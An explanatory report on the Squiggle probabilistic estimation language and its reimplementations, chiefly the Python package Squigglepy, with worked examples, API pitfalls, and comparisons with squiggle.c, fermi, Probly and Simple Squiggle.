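# Squigglepy and other versions of the Squiggle estimation language

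## What Squiggle does and why people rebuilt it

Squiggle is a small, free programming language for estimating with uncertain numbers. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) makes it. QURI is a nonprofit whose donors come mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to direct charity. Someone who thinks a project will cost between five and ten thousand dollars types `5k to 10k`, and Squiggle turns that into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible cost is. The user can then add, multiply or plot the distribution much like an ordinary number.

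QURI recommends the language, in Squiggle's *Introduction*, for estimates that rest on intuition more than on data. The stock example is the number of piano tuners in New York. Hardly anyone has data on that, but most people can guess at the pieces. A shortened version of the model looks like this:

```
people = 8.1M to 8.4M
shareWithPiano = 0.002 to 0.01
pianosPerTuner = 2k to 50k
people * shareWithPiano / pianosPerTuner
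```

The first three lines use interval notation, in which the program converts a low value and a high value into a distribution. The last line is plain arithmetic, and its result is also a distribution.

Several programmers liked Squiggle enough to want its features in other programming languages. Squigglepy, the main subject of this report, reimplements some of Squiggle's notation and functions in Python without running Squiggle's own code. Others have written versions in C and Go, including Probly.

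### From an input box to a language

Squiggle's notation for ranges, such as "5 to 10", is older than the language. Ozzie Gooen, who runs QURI, had earlier built Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold such ranges. Guesstimate used Monte Carlo estimation, which means it drew many random values, or samples, from each input and ran the calculation on every draw. It then plotted the results as a histogram.

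In QURI's technical overview *Squiggle* (2020), Gooen writes that he hoped to move the same input box into Foretold, a forecasting platform he started working on in 2018. The histograms were inadequate there because Foretold had to score forecasts, and a score depends on the height of the probability curve at the value that came true. Random draws give a slightly different curve each time, so the scores were partly random. Gooen tried smoothing the samples into a continuous curve but couldn't get this to work well, especially for long tails.

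His team then wrote an editor that combined distributions by direct numerical calculation where it could. It sent harder operations, such as multiplying two distributions, to the old Guesstimate editor, whose slightly different syntax users had to keep track of. Merging the two editors required a custom interpreter (the program that reads and runs code), and Sebastian Kosch made the first serious attempt at one. Once the interpreter existed, adding variables and functions was a small step. Gooen put about 90% of the total work into the distribution editor and 10% into the custom functions that made it a language.

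Squiggle has since partly returned to sampling. Its distributions are now sets of samples by default, and a user who wants the exact curve has to write `Sym.normal` instead of `normal`.

### The rule behind "5 to 10"

In Squiggle, the word `to` produces a lognormal distribution with the low value as its 5th percentile and the high value as its 95th, according to *Dist*, QURI's reference page for distributions. The two numbers form a 90% interval, so the user is accepting a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

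A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. It can never be zero or negative, and it has a long tail to the right, which suits things like costs and populations. The parameters follow from one fact about the normal curve, that its 5th and 95th percentiles sit 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. For a range from $L$ to $H$, with $L$ above zero:

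$$\ln L = \mu - 1.645\,\sigma, \qquad \ln H = \mu + 1.645\,\sigma$$

Adding the two equations gives $\mu$, and subtracting them gives $\sigma$:

$$\mu = \frac{\ln L + \ln H}{2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln H - \ln L}{3.29}$$

For "1 to 10", the logarithms of the endpoints are 0 and 2.303, so $\mu$ is 1.151 and $\sigma$ is 0.70. The median is $e^{\mu}$, or 3.16, which is the square root of 1 × 10. The mean is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, about 4.04. Both are well below 5.5, the midpoint that many people probably have in mind when they type the range.

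The gap between median and mean grows quickly as the range widens. For "1 to 1000" the median is 31.6 but the mean is about 287, because a few very large values in the tail pull it up. Someone who enters a very wide range to express ignorance therefore also enters a high mean, perhaps without noticing.

The same rule lets us solve the piano-tuner model by hand, since multiplying or dividing independent lognormals gives another lognormal. The median is 8.25 million people times 0.0045, divided by 10,000 pianos per tuner, or about 3.7 tuners. The variances of the logarithms add, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 to 22. Most of that spread comes from the guess about pianos per tuner.

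Squiggle does not accept a range whose low value is zero or less, because the rule uses logarithms, which don't exist for zero or negative numbers. A user who wants such a range has to name another distribution, for instance `normal({p5: -0.01, p95: 0.05})`.

Squigglepy accepts ranges that start at or below zero. Wildeford's *Squigglepy*, the package's documentation, includes both `sq.to(-0.01, 0.05)` and `sq.to(0, 3)` in its examples. These ranges can't be lognormal, so the function uses a normal distribution instead. Squiggle used to accept such ranges too. QURI's piano-tuner example from 2022 had New York growing by `-0.01 to 0.05` a year.

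This is convenient for growth rates, but it can cause errors for quantities that can't be negative. `sq.to(0, 3)` has a median of 1.5, and 5% of its samples fall below zero. Raising the low end to 0.01, with `sq.to(0.01, 3)`, makes the lognormal rule apply again and reduces the median to 0.17, a factor of nearly nine.

### What Squiggle leaves out

Squiggle's largest omission is Bayesian inference, which works backwards from an observation to revise a belief. Suppose a shop owner models weekly sales from guesses about visitor numbers and spending, and then counts one week's actual sales. Bayesian inference would calculate how far that count should shift each guess. Squiggle only calculates forwards, from the guesses to sales. QURI therefore says Squiggle is not a "probabilistic programming language", a label used in practice for tools built for inference.

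Squiggle's `.*` operator, which multiplies the heights of two curves at each point, offers a partial way around this. Multiplying a prior belief by independent evidence this way amounts to a Bayesian update once the user rescales the result. For example, combining a normal distribution of mean 10 and standard deviation 4 with one of mean 14 and standard deviation 3 gives a mean of about 12.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4. This works for combining two opinions about a single number, but it doesn't let anyone feed data into a model with many parts.

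QURI also lists slow performance on large models, almost no support for code libraries, and a likelihood of mathematical bugs among Squiggle's limitations. It points people with substantial data to Python or Julia, and people who need a full corporate risk-analysis package to commercial products. It considers Guesstimate easier for people who don't program.

### Why JavaScript

Many of those gaps would have been smaller if QURI had built on Python, which already had good probability libraries. In the 2020 overview, Gooen called Python the obvious choice in general and noted that it offered Pyro and Edward, two of the most advanced languages for probabilistic inference. He picked JavaScript, the language that web browsers run, because he wanted Squiggle programs to be small enough for people to embed in a web page and run immediately. One use he had in mind was running 30 competing Covid-19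 calculators in parallel so that a site could average or rank them.

Python ran poorly in browsers at the time, so the alternative was to run it on a server. Gooen had already tried server-side sampling with Guesstimate, and delays of around 40 to 200 milliseconds were enough to spoil the experience because users could no longer watch the answer change as they typed. He expected Python to remain less convenient than JavaScript for at least the next 5 to 15 years. Using JavaScript meant that QURI had to write its own probability code, but he thought this looked more feasible than making Python portable. All the options seemed "fairly mediocre" to him, with JavaScript a little less so.

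Gooen expected people to use Squiggle from other languages. He imagined, for example, a Python script that would generate a line of Squiggle and submit it to a forecasting site. Some users instead wanted Squiggle's conveniences inside the Python programs they were already writing.

### A language or a library?

The forum essay *what is estimational programming* argues for a dedicated language partly because the code is shorter, comparing 15 lines of Python with one line of Squiggle. One reader replied that the comparison was unfair. The reader said that anyone who regularly built distributions from a pair of percentiles in Python would write a function for it once and reuse it, while anyone who needed it only once would probably gain more from a general-purpose language than from a specialized one.

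The reply seems right as far as typing effort goes. It doesn't touch the browser, which was Gooen's actual reason for avoiding Python.

Familiarity with existing programming languages also mattered. A reader of *Squiggle*, a how-to guide posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, commented that the language was "really cool" and that they had been looking for something like it. The reader asked how much work a Python library would be, and expected to be several times more likely to use one than a brand-new language. This is one person's prediction about their own behavior, so it doesn't show how many people felt the same, but a Python library already existed, and the reply was just a link to it.

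### How Squigglepy began

Peter Wildeford announced Squigglepy on the same forum in 2022, while he was running the research organization Rethink Priorities with his co-founder Marcus Davis. He wrote that he liked Squiggle's features and intended to use it frequently. He also wanted similar functions alongside the Python packages he used for other statistical work, namely NumPy for fast arithmetic on arrays of numbers, Pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

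Squigglepy is unofficial and has no affiliation with QURI. Wildeford and Rethink Priorities support it. Wildeford remains the primary author, and he credits Agustín Covarrubias and Bernardo Baron with several key features.

Dawn Drescher had already spent a couple of weeks coding a Python version of Squiggle with a very similar name, and mentioned it in response to the Squigglepy announcement. Drescher had since turned to impact markets, schemes that fund charitable projects according to their results, and did not expect to maintain the code. Wildeford asked whether he could copy parts of it, and Drescher was delighted to let him.

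What Wildeford took fixed the clumsiest thing about Squigglepy, which was that early versions could sample from distributions but not do arithmetic on them directly. To add two distributions, `a` and `b`, a user had to write something like `sq.sample(lambda: sq.sample(a) + sq.sample(b), n=100)`, which draws one value from each, adds them, and repeats this a hundred times. Wildeford conceded in an early package description, *Squiggle programming language for intuitive probabilistic estimation features in Python*, that this was "a little less cool compared to native Squiggle". Written this way, the piano-tuner model needed three separate functions.

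With Drescher's help, version 0.12 let users write `a + b` and sample the sum afterwards. Drescher also came up with `~a`, which draws one sample from `a`, and the same release added `a @ 100`, which draws a hundred. A Squigglepy model could then read almost like the Squiggle original, except that Python doesn't let programmers define a new word to go between two numbers, so "5 to 10" has to be written `sq.to(5, 10)`.

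### Releases from 0.1 to 0.30

The early releases were rough. Safety CLI's *Squigglepy*, on a site that scans Python packages for security problems, reproduces the release notes, which list 0.1 as the "initial library". In 0.2, Wildeford renamed one function `mixture` to match Squiggle's name for a distribution that draws from one of several others with stated probabilities. Version 0.3 introduced critical bugs, which he fixed in 0.4 and 0.5. The package had no automated tests until 0.7.

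Later versions mostly added features, such as correlated inputs in 0.27, but some changed results that users may have relied on. Version 0.28 fixed `sq.pareto`, which had been drawing from a Lomax distribution. A Lomax has the same shape as a Pareto but starts at 0 instead of 1, so any earlier estimate that used the function was inaccurate.

Releases then slowed. Safety CLI's page still listed version 0.28 as the latest in 2024, about two years after the package began. By July 2026, two more releases had brought the package to 0.30.

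Wildeford still describes the package as new and "not yet in a stable production version", and he warns that future versions may break existing code. The same words appear in *Squigglepy*, the package page for 0.28, and go back to the 2022 announcement, so they may be out of date in 2026. Still, given the history of `sq.pareto`, recording the version used for an estimate would help anyone who wants to get the same answer later.

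## Building and checking an estimate in Squigglepy

The piano-tuner model takes eight lines in Squigglepy. This version is slightly shorter than the one in the package's documentation, *Squigglepy*:

```python
import squigglepy as sq
from squigglepy.numbers import K, M

people = sq.to(8.1*M, 8.4*M)
share_with_piano = sq.to(0.2, 1) * 0.01
pianos_per_tuner = sq.to(2*K, 50*K)
tuners = people * share_with_piano / pianos_per_tuner
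samples = tuners @ 1000
print(sq.get_percentiles(samples, digits=1))
```

`K` and `M` stand for a thousand and a million. The three `sq.to` lines use the same guesses as the Squiggle model, but give the share of people with a piano as a percentage. The model assumes that almost nobody owns two pianos.

The `tuners` line defines a new distribution in terms of the other three but doesn't produce any numbers yet. `@ 1000` draws a thousand samples, and `sq.get_percentiles` then returns the values at the 5th percentile, the 50th and so on. The documentation's version rounds these to whole numbers with `digits=0`, which is too coarse for an answer whose low end is around 0.6.

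The samples are an ordinary NumPy array, so any array operation works on them. For example, `np.mean(samples > 10)` estimates the chance that New York has more than ten tuners, which is about 18% under these guesses. `tuners.plot()` draws a histogram if the user has installed the package's plotting extra.

### Checking the answer by hand

The exact answer, as worked out earlier, is a lognormal distribution with a median of about 3.7 and a 90% interval of about 0.6 to 22. The mean needs one more step. The standard deviations of the three inputs' logarithms are 0.011, 0.489 and 0.978, and their squares add up to 1.197, so:

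$$\text{mean} = 3.69 \times e^{1.197/2} \approx 6.7$$

The guess about pianos per tuner accounts for 80% of that 1.197, so asking a piano tuner how many pianos they look after would improve the estimate more than checking the census.

Squigglepy's automated tests run this model with a fixed random seed, which makes the program draw the same samples every time. Two of those runs compare with the exact answer as follows:

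| Percentile | Exact | 1,000 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50th | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 95th | 22.3 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| 99th | 47.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 |

A thousand samples seem enough for a guess this rough, but a hundred are too few, at least for the tails. Fixing the seed with `sq.set_seed(42)` helps users compare two versions of a model, because otherwise some of the difference in results is due to chance.

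Few real models are this easy to solve exactly, but a weaker check still works for sums, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

### Choosing the distributions

A modeler can name a distribution instead of letting `sq.to` pick it, for instance with `sq.norm(1, 3)` or `sq.lognorm(1, 3)`. The choice hardly matters for a range this narrow, where the means are 2 and 1.83, but it matters a lot for a wide range. With a normal distribution, the median number of pianos per tuner would be 26,000 instead of 10,000. Nearly 4% of the samples would also be negative, which implies a negative number of tuners, and samples just above zero would imply an absurdly large number of tuners.

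NumPy users may misread the arguments to `sq.norm`. `sq.norm(1, 3)` has a 90% interval from 1 to 3, while NumPy's normal function takes the same two numbers as a mean and a standard deviation, which gives a 90% interval from about -3.9 to 5.9. The Squigglepy equivalent of the NumPy version is `sq.norm(mean=1, sd=3)`.

Adding `credibility=80` makes Squigglepy treat a range as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the value falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. This is useful for someone who suspects that their ranges are too narrow. If all three piano inputs were 80% intervals, the median would stay at 3.7, but the 90% interval would widen to about 0.4 to 37 and the mean would rise from 6.7 to 9.9.

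Clipping limits the range of a distribution. `sq.norm(0, 3, lclip=0, rclip=5)` moves samples below 0 up to 0 and those above 5 down to 5. About 5% of the samples then equal zero, which is fine for a quantity that can be zero but odd for something like a price. Squiggle's `truncate` function instead discards samples outside the limits.

A mixture combines several separate estimates of the same quantity. Suppose one forecaster says 1 to 3 and another says 7 to 9. `sq.mixture([sq.norm(1, 3), sq.norm(7, 9)])` draws from each forecaster's distribution half the time, so its samples cluster around 2 and 8. Adding the two distributions and halving the result would instead give a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.7, which neither forecaster considers likely. The weights can also be unequal, as in the documentation's example, which mixes three distributions with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

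A zero-inflated distribution is a mixture in which one of the options is zero. It can model the value of a project that will probably achieve nothing. For example, `sq.zero_inflated(0.6, sq.norm(1, 2))` returns 0 with 60% probability and otherwise draws from the normal distribution, so its mean is 0.6.

### Linked inputs and branches

Squigglepy draws inputs independently unless the user links them with `sq.correlate`. In the piano model, tuners might serve more pianos each in a city where more people own one. The modeler could express this with:

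```python
share_with_piano, pianos_per_tuner = sq.correlate(
    (share_with_piano, pianos_per_tuner), 0.5)
```

This has to come before the line that defines `tuners`. High shares then tend to occur with high numbers of pianos per tuner, and their effects partly cancel because the model divides one by the other. A hand calculation gives a narrower 90% interval, roughly 0.9 to 15, and a lower mean, about 5.3. If the model multiplied the two inputs, the same correlation would widen the interval.

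Squigglepy creates the correlation by reordering the samples, so each input keeps its own distribution. The 0.5 is the correlation between the samples' ranks, not their values. If the resulting correlation differs from the target by more than 0.05, Squigglepy stops with an error. This is most likely when an input can take only a few values, since there is little to reorder.

Some models need a decision in the middle. The newer documentation, *Squigglepy*, has an example of a project that costs $50,000 to $100,000, with a 30% chance of complications that add 20% to 50%. A shortened version looks like this:

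```python
def project_cost_model():
    base_cost = sq.to(50_000, 100_000)
    if sq.event(0.3):
        return base_cost * sq.uniform(1.2, 1.5)
    return base_cost

results = sq.sample(project_cost_model, n=1000)
```

`sq.sample` runs the function once per sample, so about 300 of the 1,000 runs include complications. The expected cost is about $79,900.

The last line passes the function's name without parentheses, which are easy to add by mistake. With `project_cost_model() @ 1000`, Python calls the function once, which determines whether there are complications, and then draws all 1,000 samples from that one branch. The mean is about $72,300 in most runs and about $97,600 in the rest. A mean that jumps between two values from run to run is a good sign of this mistake.

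### Working backwards from evidence

Squigglepy includes some of the Bayesian inference that Squiggle lacks. The example in its documentation is a standard puzzle about breast cancer screening, where the task is to find the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. In the group being screened, 1% of women have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't.

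The user writes a function that simulates one woman:

```python
def define_event():
    cancer = ~sq.bernoulli(0.01)
    return {'mammography': sq.event(0.8 if cancer else 0.096),
            'cancer': cancer}
```

`bayes.bayesnet` runs this a million times, discards the simulated women whose mammograms were negative, and returns the fraction of the remaining women who have cancer, a method called rejection sampling. The documented run gave 0.0772.

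Counting gives the exact answer. Of a million women, 10,000 have cancer, and 8,000 of those test positive. Another 95,040 test positive without having cancer. So the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8,000 out of 103,040, or 0.0776. `bayes.simple_bayes` calculates this directly.

Rejection sampling discarded about 90% of the simulated women here, but a million runs still left about 100,000, which is plenty. Rarer evidence leaves fewer samples and so makes the estimate less accurate. Another documented example estimates the probability of a burglary when two neighbors both phone about an alarm, which happens on about 0.2% of days. The exact answer is 0.284. A million simulated days leave only about 2,100 with both calls, and the documentation reports roughly 0.27. One of the package's automated tests simulates 30,000 days, which leaves about 60, and its expected answer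 is 0.35.

`bayesnet` also saves its simulated cases and reuses them when the user asks a second question about the same function. Squigglepy looks up the saved cases by function alone, so if the function reads a guess from elsewhere in the program and the user changes that guess, the answer stays the same. Passing `reload_cache=True` forces a new simulation.

`bayes.update` combines two distributions. Updating a prior of `sq.norm(1, 5)` on evidence of `sq.norm(2, 3)` gives a normal distribution with mean 2.53 and standard deviation 0.29, slightly narrower than the evidence alone. The function accepts only two normal distributions or two beta distributions (used for proportions). It rejects the lognormals that `sq.to` produces for positive ranges, so it can't update most of the inputs in a typical Squigglepy model.

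Wildeford describes the package's Bayesian abilities as "pretty limited" and recommends other Python packages, including PyMC and pomegranate, for anything more complex.

### Sizing a bet

`sq.kelly` turns a probability into a bet. It uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the share of one's money to stake so that it grows as fast as possible over many bets. Take a prediction market that sells a contract for $0.65 and pays $1 if some event happens. For a bettor who puts the probability at $p$ when the price is $m$, the share to stake is:

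$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

With $p$ at 0.70 and $m$ at 0.65, this is 0.05 divided by 0.35, or 14.3%. Someone with $1,000 should therefore stake $142.86, and the expected return on that stake is 7.7%.

The stake is very sensitive to the probability. At 0.67 instead of 0.70, it falls to 5.7%, so overestimating the probability by three percentage points would make the bet two and a half times as large as it should be. A bettor who gives the market price and their own estimate equal weight can use `sq.half_kelly`, which moves the probability halfway towards the price and gives a stake of 7.1%.

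### Arithmetic that Python reads differently

The documentation warns about two mistakes with `K` and `M`, one of which involves division. Python multiplies and divides from left to right, so `1/2*K` is 500. To get 1/2000, a user has to write `1/(2*K)`. The mistake makes the number a million times too large, so it is usually obvious from the result.

The other mistake is harder to notice. Python gives `@` the same priority as multiplication, so `sq.norm(2, 3) @ 2*K` draws two samples and multiplies each by 1,000. The output is two numbers around 2,500, where the user wanted 2,000 numbers around 2.5. In the piano model, `tuners @ 1*K` would give a single sample multiplied by 1,000. Checking `len(samples)` catches the mistake, and writing `@ (2*K)` fixes it.

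The `~` operator can cause a similar problem, because Python applies it before addition or multiplication. `~a + b` draws one value of `a` and adds it to the distribution `b`. If the user then draws a thousand samples of the result, only `b` varies, and the result looks more certain than it should. To draw one sample of the sum, the user needs to write `~(a + b)`.

### A variable used twice

The most serious trap involves no typing error at all. Nuño Sempere, who wrote a C version of Squiggle's functions, describes it in *Folk Wisdom*, a collection of notes on that project:

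```python
a = sq.to(1, 3)
b = 2 * a
c = b / a
```

If the program draws `a` once and uses the same value in both places, `c` is 2, as in ordinary algebra. If it draws `a` afresh each time, `c` is twice the ratio of two independent draws, with a median of 2 and a 90% interval of about 0.9 to 4.3. Sempere complains that users can't tell which they will get, because they work with "magical objects whose internals are hidden from you".

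Squigglepy almost certainly draws `a` twice. Its distributions store their parameters rather than samples, and sampling the same distribution again gives new values. Sempere doesn't show Squigglepy's result, but users can check their own installation by running `sq.get_percentiles(c @ 1000)`, which gives 2 for every percentile if the draws are shared.

Current Squiggle gives exactly 2 for `b / a`. By default it stores `a` as a list of samples, and it divides each sample of `b` by the sample of `a` at the same position. It can't pair samples this way for distributions that it stores as exact curves. In *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?*, a discussion that seems to predate the current default, a user tried to calculate the variance of a normal distribution and got -0.023 instead of 1. A value near zero is what one would expect from multiplying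 two unrelated draws where the formula calls for a square. The reply advised converting the distribution to samples first, with `SampleSet.fromDist`.

Errors of this kind can be hard to notice in a realistic model. Suppose a business will have 100 to 500 customers, each of whom brings in $30 and costs $20:

```python
customers = sq.to(100, 500)
profit = 30 * customers - 20 * customers
```

The business makes $10 per customer, so it can't lose money, and its profit has a 90% interval of $1,000 to $5,000. With separate draws for revenue and cost, the model would show a loss about 28% of the time. The mean would be about $2,520 either way, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error.

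The remedy is to draw the shared quantity once, with `~`, inside a model function:

```python
def profit():
    customers = ~sq.to(100, 500)
    return 30 * customers - 20 * customers

samples = sq.sample(profit, n=1000)
```

Within each run, `customers` is now an ordinary number, so it has the same value wherever it appears. The mammography function also draws `cancer` with `~`, because the test result has to depend on whether that particular woman has cancer.

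A model function that branches on a quantity also needs the `~`. Without it, `customers > 300` produces another distribution instead of true or false. Python's `if` normally treats that object as true, so the function would take the same branch every time.

For models without branches, a faster fix is to draw all the samples at the start with `customers = sq.to(100, 500) @ 1000`. NumPy then does the rest of the arithmetic sample by sample, much as Squiggle does.

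Modelers don't always want to share a draw, though. A second piano model in the documentation projects the number of tuners to 2030, with the population growing by `sq.to(-0.01, 0.05)` a year. (The comment beside that line gives the upper end as 4%.) The code draws one growth rate and raises it to the eighth power, so a sample with fast growth has fast growth in all eight years. This puts the 2030 population at 0.92 to 1.48 times its 2022 level. With a new draw for each year, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the range would be only 1.08 to 1.27. A single draw suits someone who is unsure about the city's average growth rate, as the variable name `avg_yearly_pct_change` suggests. Separate draws would be better for someone who is confident of the average but expects growth to vary from year to year.

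## How the other versions differ and when to choose them

Squiggle has integrations for Obsidian, VS Code and Observable, which let people use it outside QURI's website. These run Squiggle's own code, so they accept ordinary Squiggle models. Simple Squiggle, squiggle.c, fermi and Probly are reimplementations, like Squigglepy. Each covers only part of the language, so a user usually has to rewrite a model to use it there, and the rewritten model can give a different answer.

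### Squiggle inside other programs

All three integrations are for programs that run JavaScript, so they benefit from QURI's decision to write Squiggle for the browser. QURI offers Squiggle as a library for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. According to *Using Squiggle*, a programmer can use it to run a whole model or call a single function.

QURI made the extension for the code editor VS Code, which it finds useful for managing larger Squiggle projects. The extension's documentation, *Squiggle For VS Code*, describes a preview pane that updates as the user edits and saves a model.

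Jesse Hoogland, not QURI, made the plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking program. It adds a "run" button to blocks of Squiggle code, so users can keep an estimate in the same note as the reasoning behind it. Obsidian's directory lists the plugin as *Squiggle* and gives its last update as four years ago. The plugin therefore probably runs Squiggle roughly as it was in 2022, and models written for the current language may fail.

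Observable hosts notebooks that mix text, code and charts. Lieder (2022) imported a Squiggle component that a user called hazelfire had published there into a notebook. One cell defines `x=(10 to 100) * (5 to 50)`. Other cells load a file of half-life data, turn it into a Squiggle distribution with `SampleSet.fromList`, and multiply that distribution by `x`. This approach suits someone who has data for some inputs and must guess the rest.

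### Exact answers from Simple Squiggle

Simple Squiggle multiplies and divides numbers and lognormal distributions, and does nothing else. It has no variables, sums or plots. In exchange, its answers are exact, because it works on the parameters of the distributions and never draws a sample. For two independent lognormals $X$ and $Y$, the rules, which also solved the piano-tuner model by hand, are:

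$$\mu_{XY} = \mu_X + \mu_Y, \qquad \mu_{X/Y} = \mu_X - \mu_Y, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

The formula for $\sigma$ is the same in both cases, since dividing by an uncertain number adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by it.

Sempere (2022) demonstrates this in *Simple Squiggle* with a model of prison reform. The model divides the cost of a reform effort by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it would gain. A Squiggle user would name each input, but here the whole model has to go on one line, as the cost divided by the product of five other ranges. The cost is 2 to 20 billion dollars. The other ranges are the prison population (1.8 to 2.5 million), the fraction by which it falls (0.25 to 0.75), the QALYs lost per year in prison (0.2 to 5), the years by which the effort speeds up reform (5 to 50), and its chance of success (1% to 10%). The program prints each step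 of the algebra and ends with a lognormal with $\mu = 9.53$ and $\sigma = 1.60$.

Users have to convert those parameters themselves. The median is $e^{9.53}$, about 13,800 dollars per QALY, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,000 to 190,000. The mean is about 49,000, more than three times the median.

Sempere suggests using the program to check Squiggle models and to test parts of Squiggle itself. He considers it finished and doesn't plan to add features. It works well as an independent check on a model that consists only of products and quotients, but few people would want to write their main model in it.

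### squiggle.c and Sempere's reasons for it

A year later, Sempere wrote a library for C, an old and very fast programming language. In *squiggle.c*, Sempere (2023) lists speed among his reasons, along with "Because I enjoy it" and "Because C is honest". According to later documentation, he wanted a reliable alternative to Squiggle that addressed his frustrations with it.

Sempere explains the frustrations in *Time to BOTEC* (short for "back of the envelope calculation"), a comparison of programming languages for estimation. He thinks Squiggle keeps its interface simple by hiding how it works, and that this has led to a number of bugs. He makes a similar complaint about Squigglepy, but says its code is short enough for one person to read in a few afternoons. He prefers a tool he can understand completely and "operate skillfully". squiggle.c has fewer than 700 lines, with a core of under 230,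 and he encourages users to read the code.

The library keeps Squiggle's ranges, mixtures and several common distributions, but drops arithmetic on distributions. The user instead writes a function that returns one sample of the answer. The piano-tuner model becomes:

```c
double sample_tuners(uint64_t* seed)
{
    double people = sample_to(8.1e6, 8.4e6, seed);
    double share_with_piano = sample_to(0.002, 0.01, seed);
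    double pianos_per_tuner = sample_to(2e3, 50e3, seed);
    return people * share_with_piano / pianos_per_tuner;
}
```

Every variable here is an ordinary number, so a variable used twice has the same value both times. The rest of the program sets the random seed, reserves memory, calls the function many times and summarizes the results. This is much more work than in Squiggle, where the same model takes four lines.

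Sempere warns people to think carefully before using squiggle.c for anything important. He wrote it mostly for his own use and amusement, offers no guarantee that it is correct, and says he might abandon it for a version in another language. He relies on it for a few important consulting projects, but he trusts himself to use it correctly, and new users can't assume they will. He suggests that users copy the code into their own projects so that his later changes can't break them.

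His most specific warning is about `sampler_parallel`, which spreads the work over several processor threads. *Folk Wisdom* says that if a user calls it separately for two inputs, high samples of one tend to be paired with high samples of the other. In the piano-tuner model, sampling the share of piano owners and the pianos per tuner this way would narrow the answer as `sq.correlate` did, but without the user asking for a correlation. Putting the whole model in one function and sampling it once, as above, avoids the problem.

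squiggle.c suits C programmers with a large model to run many times. For a quick estimate, Sempere himself wanted something smaller.

### fermi, a calculator without "to"

In May 2024 Sempere started fermi, a calculator for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In *A minimalist calculator for fermi estimation*, he explains that Squiggle and his own other tools were sometimes "still too complicated and un-unix-like". By "unix-like" he presumably means small programs that read and write plain text and so work well together. He later added that the other tools don't start instantly. In *Fermi*, he says he makes small models more often when there is no startup delay.

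fermi drops even the word "to", so two numbers on a line are a range. Each line acts on the running result, and a line without an operator multiplies. Sempere's estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago looks like this, with shorter comments:

```
5M 12M       # people
beta 1 200   # fraction who have a piano
30 180       # minutes per tuning
/ 48 52      # weeks worked per year
/ 5 6        # days per week
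/ 6 8        # hours per day
/ 60         # minutes per hour
```

The model estimates about 1 to 104 tuners (90% interval), assuming one tuning per piano per year. A second copy in the same early documentation leaves out the days-per-week line, an easy mistake when the steps have no names, and gets 6 to 568.

In its first version, fermi could only multiply lognormals. It can now also add, subtract and divide, store variables and build mixtures. It uses exact algebra where it can and otherwise draws 100,000 samples by default. It doesn't yet have functions or histograms.

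Multiplying two beta distributions in fermi needs particular care. In an example from the early documentation, a user enters `beta 1 2` and then `beta 12 300`, and fermi returns `beta 13 302`. It adds the parameters, which is roughly how to pool two sets of evidence about the same proportion. The product of two different proportions would here have a mean of 1/3 times 12/312, or 0.013, but fermi's answer has a mean of 0.041. The current documentation doesn't repeat this example, so it's worth entering those two lines before using fermi to multiply proportions.

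### Probly and the meaning of a range

Probly is closer to a full programming language. Its creator built it in Go by modifying Starlark, a small language based on Python. Modifying the language itself let Probly keep the word `to`, which Squigglepy couldn't do in Python. Probly has loops, functions and dictionaries, and its web page plots every numeric variable in a program. But a program can't read properties such as the standard deviation from its distributions, so it can't use those values in later steps.

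*Probly*, the language's web page, credits Squiggle with the idea for `to`, but the word means something different in Probly. The two numbers are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they form an 80% interval, and the user also names the distribution. For a lognormal, the difference looks like this:

| Tool | How to write the range | Interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggle, Simple Squiggle | `1 to 10` | 90% | 4.04 |
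| Squigglepy | `sq.to(1, 10)` | 90% | 4.04 |
| squiggle.c | `sample_to(1, 10, seed)` | 90% | 4.04 |
| fermi | `1 10` | 90% | 4.04 |
| Probly | `LogNormal(1 to 10)` | 80% | 4.73 |

The median is 3.16 in every case. Probly's mean is higher because its distribution is wider, with $\sigma$ at 0.90 instead of 0.70. The gap between the means grows as the range widens. For "1 to 1000", the mean is about 287 in Squiggle and nearly 1,200 in Probly.

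The difference may not show up in the output ranges. In a model that only multiplies and divides lognormals, Probly's 80% interval has the same endpoints as Squiggle's 90% interval. For the piano-tuner model, both intervals would be about 0.6 to 22, and only the means would differ.

A user can copy Probly's "1 to 10" into Squigglepy by writing `sq.to(1, 10, credibility=80)`. The equivalent in Squiggle is about `0.72 to 13.9`. Either convention works, but people should decide how confident they are in a range before they choose its endpoints.

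Probly suits someone who wants to write a model with loops and functions in a Python-like language without setting up Python. Someone who already uses Python would probably do better with Squigglepy, which can pass its samples to other packages.

### How much speed matters

Sempere compared the speed of many languages on one small model. The model returns 0 with 60% probability, 1 with 20%, and a draw from "1 to 3" or "2 to 10" with 10% each. Each program was supposed to draw a million samples and print their mean, which should be about 0.887.

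| Program | Older times | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| squiggle.c | 37 ms | 7.2 ms |
| Python with NumPy | not listed | 118 ms |
| Squiggle | 1.536 s | 0.384 s |
| Squigglepy | 1.602 s | 1.542 s |
| Plain Python | 16.6 s | 11.9 s |

The older table uses commas as decimal points in places. For example, it gives plain Python's time as "16,641s", which means 16.641 seconds, but many readers would take it for more than four and a half hours.

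Those older times come from different dates. Sempere timed Squiggle in December 2022 and Squigglepy in June 2023, then added squiggle.c that August (*time-to-botec* change log, Sempere 2022). Squigglepy's time had been 14.3 seconds the day before the June measurement, and the log doesn't include a reason for the improvement.

Sempere thinks his times are accurate to within a factor of about two, so the older table can't show whether Squiggle or Squigglepy is faster. He also doubted that Squiggle was drawing a million samples.

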